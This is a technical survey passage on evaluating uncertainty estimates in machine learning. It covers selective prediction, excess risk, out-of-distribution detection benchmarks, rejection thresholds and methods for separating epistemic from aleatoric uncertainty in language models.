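Grading epistemic scores by ordinary rejection would do little harm if pointwise risk and excess risk ranked real inputs in nearly the same order. Paplhám and colleagues tested this in July 2026 on the datasets with repeated human labels described earlier, using fourteen methods that included deep ensembles, MC dropout, Laplace, SNGP, DDU and evidential networks. They trained networks from scratch for CIFAR-10, adapted pretrained ones for the DCIC datasets, and trained only the final part of a network to predict the ages in APPA-REAL. They ran each configuration with three random seeds, or five for APPA-REAL.

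Each method ordered the test images by its epistemic estimate. Paplhám and colleagues then ranked the methods twice, once by the normalised area under the risk–coverage curve and once by the normalised area under the excess-risk–coverage curve. They normalised the areas because many of the methods also change the predictions, and a more accurate network has smaller areas regardless of its uncertainty score. The table shows how well the two rankings agreed for log loss on images and absolute loss on ages.

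| Dataset and training labels | Excess risk as a share of pointwise risk | Rank correlation of the two across inputs | Rank correlation of the two method rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, one label per image | 69% | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| APPA-REAL, label distributions | 35% | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Pig, label distributions | 34% | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Treeversity#6, one label per image | 59% | 0.95 | 0.98 |
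| Treeversity#6, label distributions | 23% | 0.52 | 0.25 |

On most datasets, methods that did well on one test also did well on the other. The two rows for Treeversity#6, a DCIC dataset, show that this agreement depends on the networks as well as the images. When the networks were trained with one label per image, the two tests ranked the methods almost identically. When they were trained on full label distributions, their predictions came closer to the human label distributions, most of the remaining risk was noise, and the agreement fell to 0.25. Unstable rankings probably didn't cause this drop, because two seeds of the excess-risk test still agreed at 0.82. Ordinary rejection may therefore become a worse test of epistemic uncertainty as models improve.

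However, the two tests can rank methods similarly even when the correlation across inputs is low. Pig has about the same correlation as Treeversity#6, but its method rankings agreed at 0.81. Both tests use the same trained networks, so a network that happens to train well can move up both rankings. On Pig, the excess-risk rankings from two seeds agreed at only 0.56. The benchmark also ranked the methods by OOD detection. On most datasets, that ranking agreed with the excess-risk ranking much less than the selective-prediction ranking did.

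The Pareto gap suggests that current methods separate the two uncertainties poorly. On most of the datasets it is a weak test, because a single true score is close to optimal for every trade-off. On the exceptions, Pig and Treeversity#6, a method with good separate estimates could gain by combining them. For the median method, the best weighted sum of its two estimates had a gap only 4% smaller than its best single estimate on Pig and 9% smaller on Treeversity#6, leaving gaps of 0.40 and 0.28. Even these gains are optimistic, because Paplhám and colleagues chose the weights on the test images.

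The benchmark used only two datasets and one network architecture per dataset, which is limited evidence for a general conclusion. A poor result also doesn't show which source of excess risk a method missed. Paplhám and colleagues call for more datasets that have repeated labels and on which pointwise risk and excess risk differ.

### Setting a threshold

The areas compare scores over all thresholds, but deploying a model requires choosing a single threshold. If the score is an accurate estimate of pointwise risk, the threshold is the loss assigned to a rejection. But many scores only rank inputs, and others are far from the right scale, so it is safer to choose the threshold using held-out data.

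1. Sort the held-out inputs by their score.
2. For each k from 0 to N, add up the losses on the first k inputs and the rejection costs of the other N − k.
3. Find the k with the lowest total, and set the threshold between the scores in positions k and k + 1.
4. Measure the cost again on data that played no part in the choice, because the lowest of many noisy totals tends to be too low.

With a rejection cost of 15 and the pointwise-risk score, the totals for zero to five accepted inputs are 75, 61, 52, 49, 54 and 60, so the model should accept three. It should reject the fourth because that input's risk is 20, which is more than the cost of rejecting it. Comparing the rejection cost with the average risk of the accepted inputs would give the wrong answer, since that average is only 12 when the model accepts all five, even though the total is then 60.

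When an expert handles the rejected inputs, the expert can also predict the held-out cases. The cost of rejecting a case in step 2 is then the expert's loss plus the fee. This method needs only one outcome per case and allows for imperfect experts.

Some applications set a maximum error rate instead of a cost. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) studies models that identify molecules from mass spectra. It chooses a threshold that keeps the risk below a target at a stated confidence level, then uses separate data to check the risk and measure the coverage. The confidence level matters because a good result on a small sample can be luck. If a model makes no errors on 100 accepted cases, its true error rate could still be almost 3% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% at the same confidence level takes about 300 cases without an error. These figures apply to a threshold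 fixed in advance, and trying many thresholds on the same cases requires a stricter bound. In either case, the bound holds only for new inputs from the same population as the held-out ones.

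## Testing a score by rejecting out-of-distribution inputs

The error bounds in the last section do not cover out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different distribution than the training inputs. An example is a scan from a machine that the hospital bought after training. Researchers often test epistemic scores by how well they pick out OOD inputs, partly because this test needs no labels. However, a score can pass the test perfectly and still contain no information about excess risk.

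### Running the test

The tester needs a trained model, a score, a set of in-distribution test inputs and at least one OOD set.

1. Choose near OOD sets, which resemble the training data, and far ones, which do not.
2. Compute the score for every input in each set.
3. Compare every OOD input with every in-distribution input. The share of pairs in which the OOD input has the higher score, with ties counting as half, is the AUROC.
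4. Lower the threshold until it flags 95% of the OOD inputs, and record the share of in-distribution inputs that it also flags. This is the false-positive rate at 95% detection.
5. Average the results for the near and far sets separately.

Suppose two in-distribution inputs have scores of 0.1 and 0.4, and two OOD inputs have scores of 0.3 and 0.9. Of the four pairs of one in-distribution and one OOD input, the OOD input scores higher in all but one (0.3 against 0.4), so the AUROC is 0.75. With only two OOD inputs, detecting at least 95% of them means detecting both. A threshold just below 0.3 does this but also flags the in-distribution input at 0.4, so the false-positive rate is 50%.

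Papers define the second measure in opposite ways. Paplhám and colleagues use the definition above. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold so that the model accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, and reports the share of OOD inputs it accepts. The two definitions can give very different results. If scores are Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for in-distribution inputs and mean 3 and standard deviation 2 for OOD inputs, the first definition gives 61% and the second 25%.

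Neither measure depends on how common OOD inputs are in practice. If only one input in a hundred is OOD, about five out of six alarms will be false even for a detector that catches 95% of OOD inputs and wrongly flags only 5% of in-distribution ones.

The choice of OOD sets matters as much as the choice of measure. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, Paplhám and colleagues use photographs from CIFAR-100 as the near set, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as the far sets. All of these sets contain new subjects, a change researchers call semantic shift. Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but their correct labels stay the same, as when a familiar kind of scan comes from a different hospital.

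An OOD set can also differ from the training data in ways the tester did not intend. For the APPA-REAL face photographs, the benchmark's near set consists of drawings, dolls and animals that a face detector picked out of web images. A logistic regression on the network's features separated this set from APPA-REAL with an AUROC of 0.98. As a control, Paplhám and colleagues replaced the near set with ordinary photographs of single human faces from the same web source, and the AUROC was still 0.94. Much of the difference between the near set and APPA-REAL therefore comes from the style of the source, which is unrelated to whether a face has an age that someone could guess.

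### The best detector is a ratio of densities

Let p_id(x) be the density of in-distribution inputs at x, and p_ood(x) the density of OOD inputs. Suppose a false alarm costs c₁ and a missed OOD input costs c₂. Flagging x adds c₁ · p_id(x) to the expected cost, and letting it through adds c₂ · p_ood(x). The cheapest detector therefore flags x when

p_ood(x) / p_id(x) > c₁ / c₂

The costs affect the threshold but not the score on the left. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this ratio gives the highest possible detection rate at every false-positive rate, so no other score has a higher AUROC.

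Neither density depends on the labels, the loss or the model. If every label in a training set of cats and dogs were replaced with a coin flip, the noise and the model's errors would change, but the best OOD detector would stay the same. Choosing a different OOD set would change the best detector without changing the model's excess risk at any given input.

The test also ignores how a score orders the in-distribution inputs. For example, a score that is 1 for every OOD input and 0 for every in-distribution input has an AUROC of 1, but it would do no better than chance on the excess-risk–coverage curve of the last section.

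The two orders disagree about inputs 1 and 5 of the running example. A density ratio would flag input 1, which has no training data nearby but an excess risk of 0, and pass input 5, which has plenty of data nearby but an excess risk of 16. Posterior excess risk is high at both inputs, so it justifies flagging input 1 but not passing input 5.

Paplhám and colleagues built a one-dimensional regression problem in which they could calculate the ideal OOD score and the ideal excess-risk score exactly. The true function oscillates quickly on the left of the interval, the noise is large on the right, and training data are very sparse around one point in between. They used each score to reject a fifth of the interval. The OOD score rejected the sparse region, while the excess-risk score rejected places where the prediction was wrong. Of the inputs rejected by either score, at most 35% were rejected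 by both. The model could represent the true function, so misspecification did not cause the disagreement.

### Whether epistemic uncertainty disappears with more data

Li and colleagues also argue that epistemic uncertainty is the wrong OOD score because it depends on the amount of training data. As in-distribution data accumulate, the posterior over a model's parameters narrows and its epistemic uncertainty shrinks, so eventually no input would count as OOD. The density ratio does not change with the amount of data the model has seen.

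For the straight line through the origin from the section on ensembles, the prediction at x has variance x²σ²/Σxᵢ². If the training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the variance at x = 10 is about σ² after 300 examples and 0.01σ² after 30,000, even though x = 10 is equally far outside the training range in both cases. If the true function is such a line, the low variance is appropriate, and a test that penalises the model for a low score there penalises good extrapolation.

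To test the effect, Li and colleagues trained a final layer on the features of an existing network to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and used the Laplace approximation to estimate the layer's uncertainty. As they added training data, the posterior narrowed and OOD detection got worse, falling towards the performance of a network with no epistemic estimate.

The argument requires that the training data determine the parameters. They do for a straight line and for a single layer on fixed features, but a flexible model can contain many functions that agree on all the training data and differ elsewhere. In Young's example of the hidden bit, the uncertainty at the unseen input never shrinks, however many examples the model gets. An ideal Bayesian with a flexible enough prior could therefore stay uncertain far from the data. So epistemic uncertainty vanishes in some models but not in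 all. The objection that the density ratio ignores labels and loss does not depend on whether it vanishes.

### Why uncertainty scores make unreliable detectors

A supervised network learns only features that help predict its training labels. One trained to tell cars from trucks need not learn what distinguishes a dog from either, and may classify a dog as a truck with high confidence. Li and colleagues observed this with a network trained on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks. They scored dogs by the Mahalanobis distance, the distance from an image's features to the nearest class average, adjusted for how the features vary. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because the network gave cats and dogs overlapping features. Feature collapse, described earlier for distance-based methods, has the same effect.

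Familiar inputs can also look uncertain. Some photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, show objects from several classes, so networks trained on it are rightly unsure how to label them. When Li and colleagues compared such photographs with images from a matching OOD set, scores based on the networks' outputs separated the two with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The networks made the reverse error on OOD pictures of striped textures, classifying them about as confidently as familiar images. Across 14 ImageNet models, output-based scores accepted over 60% of OOD images on average when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

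These scores, such as entropy and the probability of the top class, measure total uncertainty, so they could not reliably distinguish ambiguous images from out-of-distribution ones. Ambiguity would not affect a perfect epistemic score, but that score would still fail to flag any new class that every plausible version of the network classifies confidently.

Some apparent failures may be harmless. Li and colleagues tested a language model trained on one dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its uncertainty scores failed to flag over 95% of the examples from another dataset, SNLI, which is no better than flagging at random. But SNLI poses the same task with the same three labels, so the model may have had good reason to be confident. Without the losses on those examples, we can't tell from a poor AUROC whether the model was overconfident or had generalised successfully.

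The training density is also an imperfect substitute for the ratio. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar and OOD inputs follow Gaussians with means 0 and 2, both with standard deviation 1. An input at −3 is rare in training but even rarer among OOD inputs, so the best detector ranks it as safe, while a low-density score flags it. The AUROC is 0.86 for the exact training density and 0.92 for the ratio. A better model of the training data cannot close this gap, because the missing information is about the OOD inputs. Changing the coordinates, for example by taking logarithms, can also change how inputs rank by density, but not how they rank by the ratio.

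### How OOD rankings compare with excess-risk rankings

Scores with different ideals could still rank the same practical methods highest. To check this, Paplhám and colleagues ranked the methods in their July 2026 benchmark once by AUROC and once by the normalised area under the excess-risk–coverage curve. The table gives the rank correlations between the two scores for the same losses as in the last section.

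| Dataset and training labels | Near OOD sets | Far OOD sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, one label per image | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| DCIC, label distributions (median) | not tested | 0.21 |
| APPA-REAL, label distributions | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| APPA-REAL, one label per image | 0.17 | 0.02 |

With fourteen methods, a correlation below 0.53 is not significantly different from zero at the 5% level, so only the 0.64 is clear evidence of agreement. That correlation fell to 0.17 when the same kind of network learned from one label per photograph. Random variation between training runs does not explain the low correlations on CIFAR-10H, because rankings from two seeds had an average correlation of 0.93 for excess risk and 0.91 for near OOD detection. The results depend somewhat on the choice of loss. When Paplhám and colleagues measured excess risk on CIFAR-10H with the Brier score or zero–one loss, its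 correlations with OOD detection were between 0.22 and 0.53.

On CIFAR-10, the methods ranked almost identically on near and far OOD detection (correlation 0.92), so adding more OOD sets may not make the test more informative about excess risk.

Individual methods ranked very differently across tasks. On CIFAR-10H, the deep ensemble ranked first at detecting near OOD images but eighth at identifying excess risk, while SWAG ranked eleventh at near OOD detection and second on excess risk. SNGP ranked third on excess risk but only twelfth at near OOD detection, even though its epistemic estimate depends on distance from the training data.

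The contrast was greatest on the DCIC datasets, where the OOD images came from the other datasets in the collection. The table gives averages over eight datasets for networks trained on label distributions, with ranks out of fifteen in brackets. A lower excess-risk area is better, and a random order scores 1. The variational network learns a mean and a variance for each weight.

| Method | AUROC | Normalised excess-risk area |
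|---|---|---|
| DDU | 0.921 (1) | 0.949 (14) |
| Laplace | 0.843 (2) | 0.523 (5) |
| SNGP | 0.793 (4) | 0.553 (10) |
| Deep ensemble | 0.790 (5) | 0.513 (3) |
| Variational network | 0.500 (15) | 0.511 (2) |

DDU, which uses feature density as its score, was the best OOD detector but almost useless for finding excess risk. On MiceBone, one of the eight datasets, its AUROC was 0.974, but its excess-risk area was 1.18, worse than a random order. The variational network was no better than chance at detecting OOD images but second best at finding excess risk. Someone choosing a method by AUROC would have picked DDU and ruled out the variational network.

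The order in the middle of the excess-risk ranking means less, because the methods from second to thirteenth place had areas between 0.51 and 0.59. DDU did not fail on every dataset. It came fifth on CIFAR-10H, and ninth on DCIC when the networks learned from one label per image. Low feature density seems to coincide with the network's errors on some datasets but not on others.

*Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) reports a similar reversal for medical networks. Feature-based scores detected OOD inputs better than confidence-based scores but were worse at finding the network's wrong predictions. Filtering inputs with feature-based scores could therefore lower the accuracy of the remaining predictions.

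A score can also do well on both tests by measuring only distance from the training data, because OOD inputs usually lie farther from that data than familiar ones do, and predictions often get worse with distance. To check whether a score measures anything more, a tester can compare familiar and OOD inputs that lie equally far from the training data.

### When rejecting unfamiliar inputs is the purpose

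These objections don't apply when the user wants OOD detection. Wizgall and colleagues generally argue for comparing estimates with a known ground truth, but they accept that an epistemic score intended for OOD detection should be tested on that task. A hospital that installs a new scanner may want a warning that the new images differ from the training data before anyone has labelled them. If the images show a disease outside the model's classes, every prediction the model can make is wrong, so its excess risk over the known classes is not the relevant quantity.

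An epistemic score used to reject OOD inputs, however, should be compared with detectors built for that purpose. On APPA-REAL, the logistic regression mentioned earlier separated the near set with an AUROC of 0.98, while the fourteen uncertainty methods scored between 0.48 and 0.68 with the same features. The regression had the advantage of training on examples of the OOD images, but its result shows that the features contained the necessary information and that the uncertainty scores did not capture it.

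Examples of OOD inputs help only if future OOD inputs resemble them. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class for anything else. The network then put bottles and cans in the third class, but not reliably hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. They found the same limit with the Mahalanobis distance. Keeping only the feature directions that best separated a particular OOD set raised the AUROC by over ten percentage points on average, but directions chosen for one set made detection worse on others.

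Larger models reduce the problem but do not remove it. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both familiar and OOD features to estimate the best result that any feature-based score could achieve. Even with features from a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult OOD set was more than five percentage points below perfect.

Training a model to detect OOD inputs can also make it classify some of them less accurately. In outlier exposure, the network learns to give every class the same probability on a set of outside images. In tests by Li and colleagues, this improved detection on most of the new-class sets but cut accuracy by more than ten percentage points on images of familiar classes under changed conditions. A user therefore has to decide whether the model should flag images from the new scanner or diagnose them correctly. An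 AUROC computed on covariate-shifted images is higher when the model flags them, even if it would have diagnosed them correctly.

### One rule for difficult and unfamiliar inputs

Most deployed models need to reject both difficult and unfamiliar inputs. An input can pass separate thresholds for pointwise risk and for an OOD score and still not be worth accepting. Paplhám and colleagues note that the ideal score changes when OOD detection and the model's own task are treated as a single problem, and cite work on this by Xia and Bouganis and by Franc and co-authors. Extending Chow's rule from the last section gives one such score.

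Let π be the share of OOD inputs among those the deployed model will meet, and let ρ(x) be the density ratio p_ood(x)/p_id(x). By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input at x is OOD is

w(x) = πρ(x) / (πρ(x) + 1 − π)

Suppose a prediction on an OOD input costs c on average, and a rejection costs ε whatever the input. If the input is familiar, the expected loss is the pointwise risk R(x). The model should therefore predict when

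(1 − w(x)) · R(x) + w(x) · c ≤ ε

In the table, 5% of inputs are OOD. The loss is 100 for a prediction on an OOD input and 15 for a rejection. The density ratios are illustrative.

| Input | Pointwise risk | Density ratio | Probability of OOD | Expected cost of predicting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 51% | 51.8 | reject |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | predict |
| 3 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 21 | reject |
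| 4 | 12 | 1 | 5% | 16.4 | reject |
| 5 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | reject |

Inputs 3 and 5 are too difficult, and input 1 is too likely to be OOD. Input 4 would pass separate thresholds for risk and OOD probability, because its risk of 12 is below the rejection cost of 15 and its 5% chance of being OOD is below the 15% needed to reject an otherwise easy input. It is rejected because its combined cost exceeds 15.

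For a classifier under zero–one loss, every prediction on an unseen class is an error, so c is 1. The rule is then to predict when the probability that the input is in-distribution, multiplied by the probability that the prediction is correct given an in-distribution input, is at least 1 − ε. If both probabilities are 0.9, the prediction has an 81% chance of being correct, so a user who requires 85% should reject the input.

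When rejected inputs go to an expert who charges a fee δ, the excess risk replaces the pointwise risk, as in the last section. For OOD inputs, c becomes the amount by which the model's loss exceeds the expert's. The model predicts when the weighted sum is at most δ.

This rule needs estimates of probability and loss in the right units, but many OOD scores only rank inputs. One remedy is to train a small classifier on the score, using equal numbers of familiar and OOD examples. If its output s is a calibrated probability that an input is OOD, the density ratio given the score is s/(1 − s), which can go into the formula for w. The correction for π can be large. If 5% of inputs are OOD, an output of 0.95 corresponds to an OOD probability of only 50%.

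Adding two scores avoids this work but has no such justification. Li and colleagues added the normalised Mahalanobis distance to a confidence score and found that the sum helped some models on one OOD set but had no clear advantage on two others. They measured only OOD detection, so the sum might be useful for rejecting both kinds of input, but its weights may not reflect the costs.

The user also has to specify π, c and ε, which can change the decision. If only 3% of inputs were OOD, the expected cost at input 4 would be 14.6 and the model should predict. It is therefore worth testing the rule on several mixtures of familiar and OOD inputs and, for each mixture, adding the losses on accepted inputs to the cost of rejections. A rule that beats separate thresholds only at one assumed share of OOD inputs is a poor choice for a hospital that does not know how often its scanners or patients will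 change.

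## Separating the two uncertainties in language models

A language model answers in free text, which complicates the methods described so far. The same answer can have many wordings, so ten different outputs may all mean the same thing. A question can also have many right answers, so varied outputs may reflect that rather than a lack of knowledge.

Suppose a user asks a model to name a city in France, and then asks what year an obscure French mayor was born. For the first question, the model gives a probability of one fifth to each of Paris, Lyon, Marseille, Lille and Nice. For the second, it gives one fifth to each year from 1841 to 1845. Suppose also that people asked to name a French city choose equally often among the same five, and that the mayor was born in 1843.

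| | Name a city in France | The mayor's birth year |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise risk, log loss | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Aleatoric uncertainty, log loss | 1.61 | 0 |
| Excess risk, log loss | 0 | 1.61 |
| Chance of a wrong answer | 0 | 80% |

Under log loss, the pointwise risk is log 5, or 1.61, for both questions. All of the city question's risk is noise, because the model's probabilities match people's choices. A better model would give 1843 a probability of 1, so the risk on the year question is all excess risk. The last row uses a different loss, which counts any French city as correct, so the city question has no risk of either kind. The result therefore depends on whether the loss scores the whole distribution of answers or only whether one answer is acceptable.

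The question "When did *The Office* end?" is ambiguous because the British and American series ended at different times. Any French city will satisfy a user who asks for one, but here the model should ask which series the user means.

### Entropy over meanings

Kuhn and co-authors introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to account for different wordings of the same answer. Kuan, Huang and Lee (2026) use it in *Walking Through Uncertainty*.

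1. Sample ten answers at a temperature of 1. (Temperature controls how random the output is.)
2. Use a language-inference model to check, for pairs of answers, whether each implies the other in the context of the question. If both implications hold, put the two answers in the same group.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group.
4. Calculate the entropy of the group probabilities.

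If the model's probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each group can replace them. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) credits this version to Farquhar and co-authors (2024). Ten different wordings of "1843" form one group, so their semantic entropy is 0, whereas the entropy of the exact wordings would be 2.30.

Semantic entropy measures total uncertainty. It is what the model's average log loss would be if its own probabilities were correct, and it is 1.61 for both the city and the year. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove that no function of the predicted distribution can separate the epistemic and aleatoric parts. For any predicted distribution over K answers, the true distribution might match it exactly, which makes the excess risk zero. Or the truth might be the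 single answer with the lowest predicted probability. That probability is at most 1/K, so the excess risk is at least log K.

Semantic entropy also misses repeated errors. If the model always gives 1848 as the birth year, the entropy is zero even though the answer is wrong. *Uncovering Confident Failures* adds an epistemic term that compares several language models of similar size. The term measures how much less similar answers from different models are than answers from the same model. It can expose an error that only one model makes, but like any ensemble method, it misses errors that all the models share.

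### Asking again with an answer in the prompt

The predicted distribution alone is not enough to separate the two uncertainties, so Yadkori and co-authors proposed in 2024 to observe how it changes when an answer is inserted in the prompt. They assumed that the inserted answer would influence the model's next answer if the model lacked knowledge, but not if the question was open. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) adapts their method to computer code and keeps its main steps.

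1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Add one of them to the prompt, ask again, and record the probabilities of the new answers. Repeat this for the other answers.
3. Group equivalent answers and combine the probabilities into a joint distribution over first and second answers.
4. Calculate the mutual information between the two.

For simplicity, suppose each question has only two candidate answers, each with a probability of 0.5. If the model has a 0.9 probability of repeating whichever birth year is in the prompt, the mutual information is 0.37. If mentioning Lyon in the prompt leaves the city probabilities at 0.5, the mutual information is zero.

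This resembles the pair training described earlier, but pair training uses real labels and penalises the network for using the first one poorly. Iterated prompting inserts the model's own guesses, and ordinary training does not ensure that the model responds to them as the method assumes. For example, a model might avoid repetition and name the other city with a probability of 0.9. Mutual information measures any dependence between the answers, whether the model copies or avoids the first one, so it would again be 0.37 and the open question would look like a gap in knowledge.

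### Probes trained against a larger model

In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) used a larger model as a substitute for the truth. They worked with single tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model produces one at a time.

1. Run a small and a large model on text that neither saw in training, such as new Wikipedia articles.
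2. Keep the tokens at which the small model's entropy falls within a narrow band.
3. Label a token epistemic if the large model's entropy there is close to zero, and "aleatoric-like" if it falls within the same band as the small model's.
4. Train a probe, here a linear classifier, to predict the label from the small model's internal activations.

The two models' entropies are strongly correlated, so without the narrow band, a probe could do well using only the small model's entropy.

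For LLaMA models with 7 and 65 billion parameters, the probe had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.54 for the small model's entropy. A probe trained only on Wikipedia still reached 0.79 on code and 0.88 on question-and-answer forums. The task was easier than a practical one because it left out tokens where the large model's entropy was between the two categories. When Ahdritz and colleagues included those tokens, accuracy fell from about 85% to 75%.

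The labels also depend on what the large model has learned. If neither model has learned the mayor's birth year, the probe's training data will label that uncertainty as noise. Uncertainty about a token is also not always uncertainty about a fact. After "The mayor was born in", a model may split its probability between a year and a place, even if it can supply both.

Ahdritz and colleagues used the same labels to test a training-free method related to iterated prompting. They inserted a likely next token after a copy of the prompt, repeated the prompt, and measured how far the entropy fell. As they hoped, a small network trained on artificial questions copied the inserted answer when the question had a fixed answer and ignored it when answers were random. On real text, LLaMA models had AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.71, while Pythia models were close to chance at about 0.54. Even with LLaMA, leaving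 out the marker that separates documents reduced the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.56.

### Tests on questions with known answer distributions

Before 2025, researchers tested uncertainty scores mostly on questions with one right answer, such as the trivia questions in TriviaQA. The aleatoric uncertainty of such a question is zero, so its pointwise risk and excess risk are equal. A score for total uncertainty then looks like a good epistemic score, and the test cannot show whether a method has separated epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

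Tomov and colleagues show why entropy works on these questions. The excess risk is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer. When entropy is high, no answer has a high probability, including the right one, so the excess risk cannot be low. Low entropy is less conclusive because the model may be confidently wrong, but a low average loss limits how often this happens. Suppose half of a model's predictions give one answer a probability of at least 99%. Each wrong one has a loss of at least 4.6. If the average loss over all questions is 0.46, at most 20% of these confident predictions can be wrong.

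Neither argument holds for questions with several answers. To test scores on such questions, Tomov and colleagues extended two existing datasets. *MAQA* (2024) contains questions with several right answers, and AmbigQA contains ambiguous questions. For 468 MAQA questions and 2,553 AmbigQA questions, they estimated the true distribution by counting how often English Wikipedia supports each answer. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", they counted 188 cases for Elsa and 91 for Anna, giving probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. They call the new versions MAQA* and AmbigQA*.

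They then measured how often each score correctly ranked two questions by excess risk, where 0.5 is chance. The table averages their results over six language models. The ensemble row uses the mutual information among three different models.

| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Iterated prompting | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Linear probe | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
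| Ensemble | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

Iterated prompting did no better than semantic entropy, even though Yadkori and co-authors designed it for questions with several answers. Tomov and colleagues trained their probes to predict the excess risk of whole answers, whereas the 2024 work used a larger model's entropy at single tokens as the target. The probe result is therefore not a direct replication, but it suggests that success with tokens does not easily carry over to answers. On the most ambiguous questions, many scores tended to fall as excess risk rose. This makes sense for entropy, because a model that concentrates on one answer has low entropy but is far from a reference distribution that includes many.

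The test's weak point is its reference distribution. A model that answers "Elsa" with probability 0.99 and "Anna" with probability 0.01 has an excess risk of about 0.9, although it never gives a wrong answer. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown language models would approach these Wikipedia frequencies with unlimited data. Their results are strong evidence that the scores do not measure distance from a distribution of answers, but do not show that the scores fail to find wrong answers.

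### Newer estimates of the noise

Some of the 2026 work estimates the noise directly. For ambiguous questions, a 2024 method by Hou and co-authors generates several clarifications of the question, has the model answer each one, and treats the variation in answers between clarifications as aleatoric. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, argue that using the answers mixes the model's ignorance into the estimate. A model that has learned only when the American *Office* ended may give that date for the British series too, which hides the ambiguity. A model may also answer two equivalent clarifications differently, which makes an unambiguous question look ambiguous.

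Nahum and colleagues therefore leave out the answers. They generate clarifications, group those with the same meaning, and calculate the entropy of the groups. Two equally likely readings of the question about *The Office* give an entropy of 0.69, whatever dates the model would give. Across three benchmarks, the method detected ambiguous questions with an average AUROC of 0.633, compared with 0.609 for methods that use answers, and used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. Its estimate was also less correlated with epistemic uncertainty.

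The gain in accuracy is small, and 0.633 is still not far above chance. Ignorance can still affect the estimate, because a model that has never encountered the British series cannot suggest it as a reading. By design, the method also ignores clear questions with many right answers, so the question about a French city would count as noise-free.

Noise can also come from examples in the prompt. With in-context learning, the user includes a few solved examples, and the model infers the task from them without changing its weights. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (Chung, Song and colleagues, 2026) estimates the noise in this setting from the model's activations.

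1. Find the attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that matter most for the task. To do this, shuffle the example labels, restore one head at a time to its average activation on correct examples, and see how much the right answer's probability recovers.
2. For a new prompt, add up the activations of these heads at the final token. Chung and colleagues call the sum a self-function vector and treat it as a representation of the inferred task.
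3. Add this vector to the model's hidden state and calculate the entropy of the new prediction. This is the aleatoric estimate.
4. Subtract it from the entropy of the ordinary prediction to get the epistemic estimate.

In theory, step 3 should average the entropy over many tasks that the examples might represent. Chung and colleagues use a single vector, after finding that averaging over several had little effect. But with one vector, the difference in step 4 is no longer a mutual information and can be negative.

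Their test changes one kind of uncertainty at a time, using multiple-choice vocabulary questions with one or two right answers. To vary aleatoric uncertainty, they flip some example labels or change how many examples have two right answers. To add epistemic uncertainty, they rephrase the final question and insert special characters without changing its meaning. They chose these changes after synthetic experiments with an established method for splitting uncertainty. In large models, each change mainly affected the intended kind of uncertainty, but in small models it affected both.

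Chung and colleagues report that their method is more reliable than the alternatives, but the test checks only whether an estimate rises with the amount of disturbance, not whether it has the right size. For example, flipping 20% of the labels in a yes-or-no task gives a true entropy of 0.50 and flipping half gives 0.69, but an estimate that rose from 0.01 to 0.02 would still pass.

### Rejection tests on question answering

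Most studies of language models still test uncertainty scores by rejection, which requires deciding whether each answer is right. Kuan and colleagues first generate one answer at temperature 0.1, so that it is close to the model's most likely answer, and check whether it is correct. They calculate the score from ten further samples, then reject the questions with the highest scores and draw an accuracy–rejection curve. Many papers summarise the curve by the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for a random one.

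*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset designed to show how the type of question affects this test. It has 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single right answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one that lacks the information needed to answer it. GPT-5 rewrote the questions and people checked them. The table gives the average PRR over five language models.

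| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Model's stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

All 16 uncertainty scores that Goloburda and colleagues tested got worse on questions with several right answers and on ambiguous questions, but for opposite reasons. Having several right answers raises the uncertainty of correct responses. If a model divides its probability equally among N valid answers, the negative log probability of each is log N, so a question with 100 equally likely valid answers looks very uncertain even if the model cannot get it wrong. On ambiguous questions, incorrect responses often had low uncertainty, because models settled on one reading and answered consistently. Goloburda and colleagues counted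 a response to an ambiguous question as correct only if it asked for clarification, which the models almost never did.

A PRR of 0.43 is useful for finding wrong answers, even though semantic entropy was close to chance on MAQA*. The results are compatible because the two tests use different losses. Goloburda and colleagues accept any valid answer, while Tomov and colleagues penalise departures from a reference distribution. Goloburda and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so the figures may not apply to those models.

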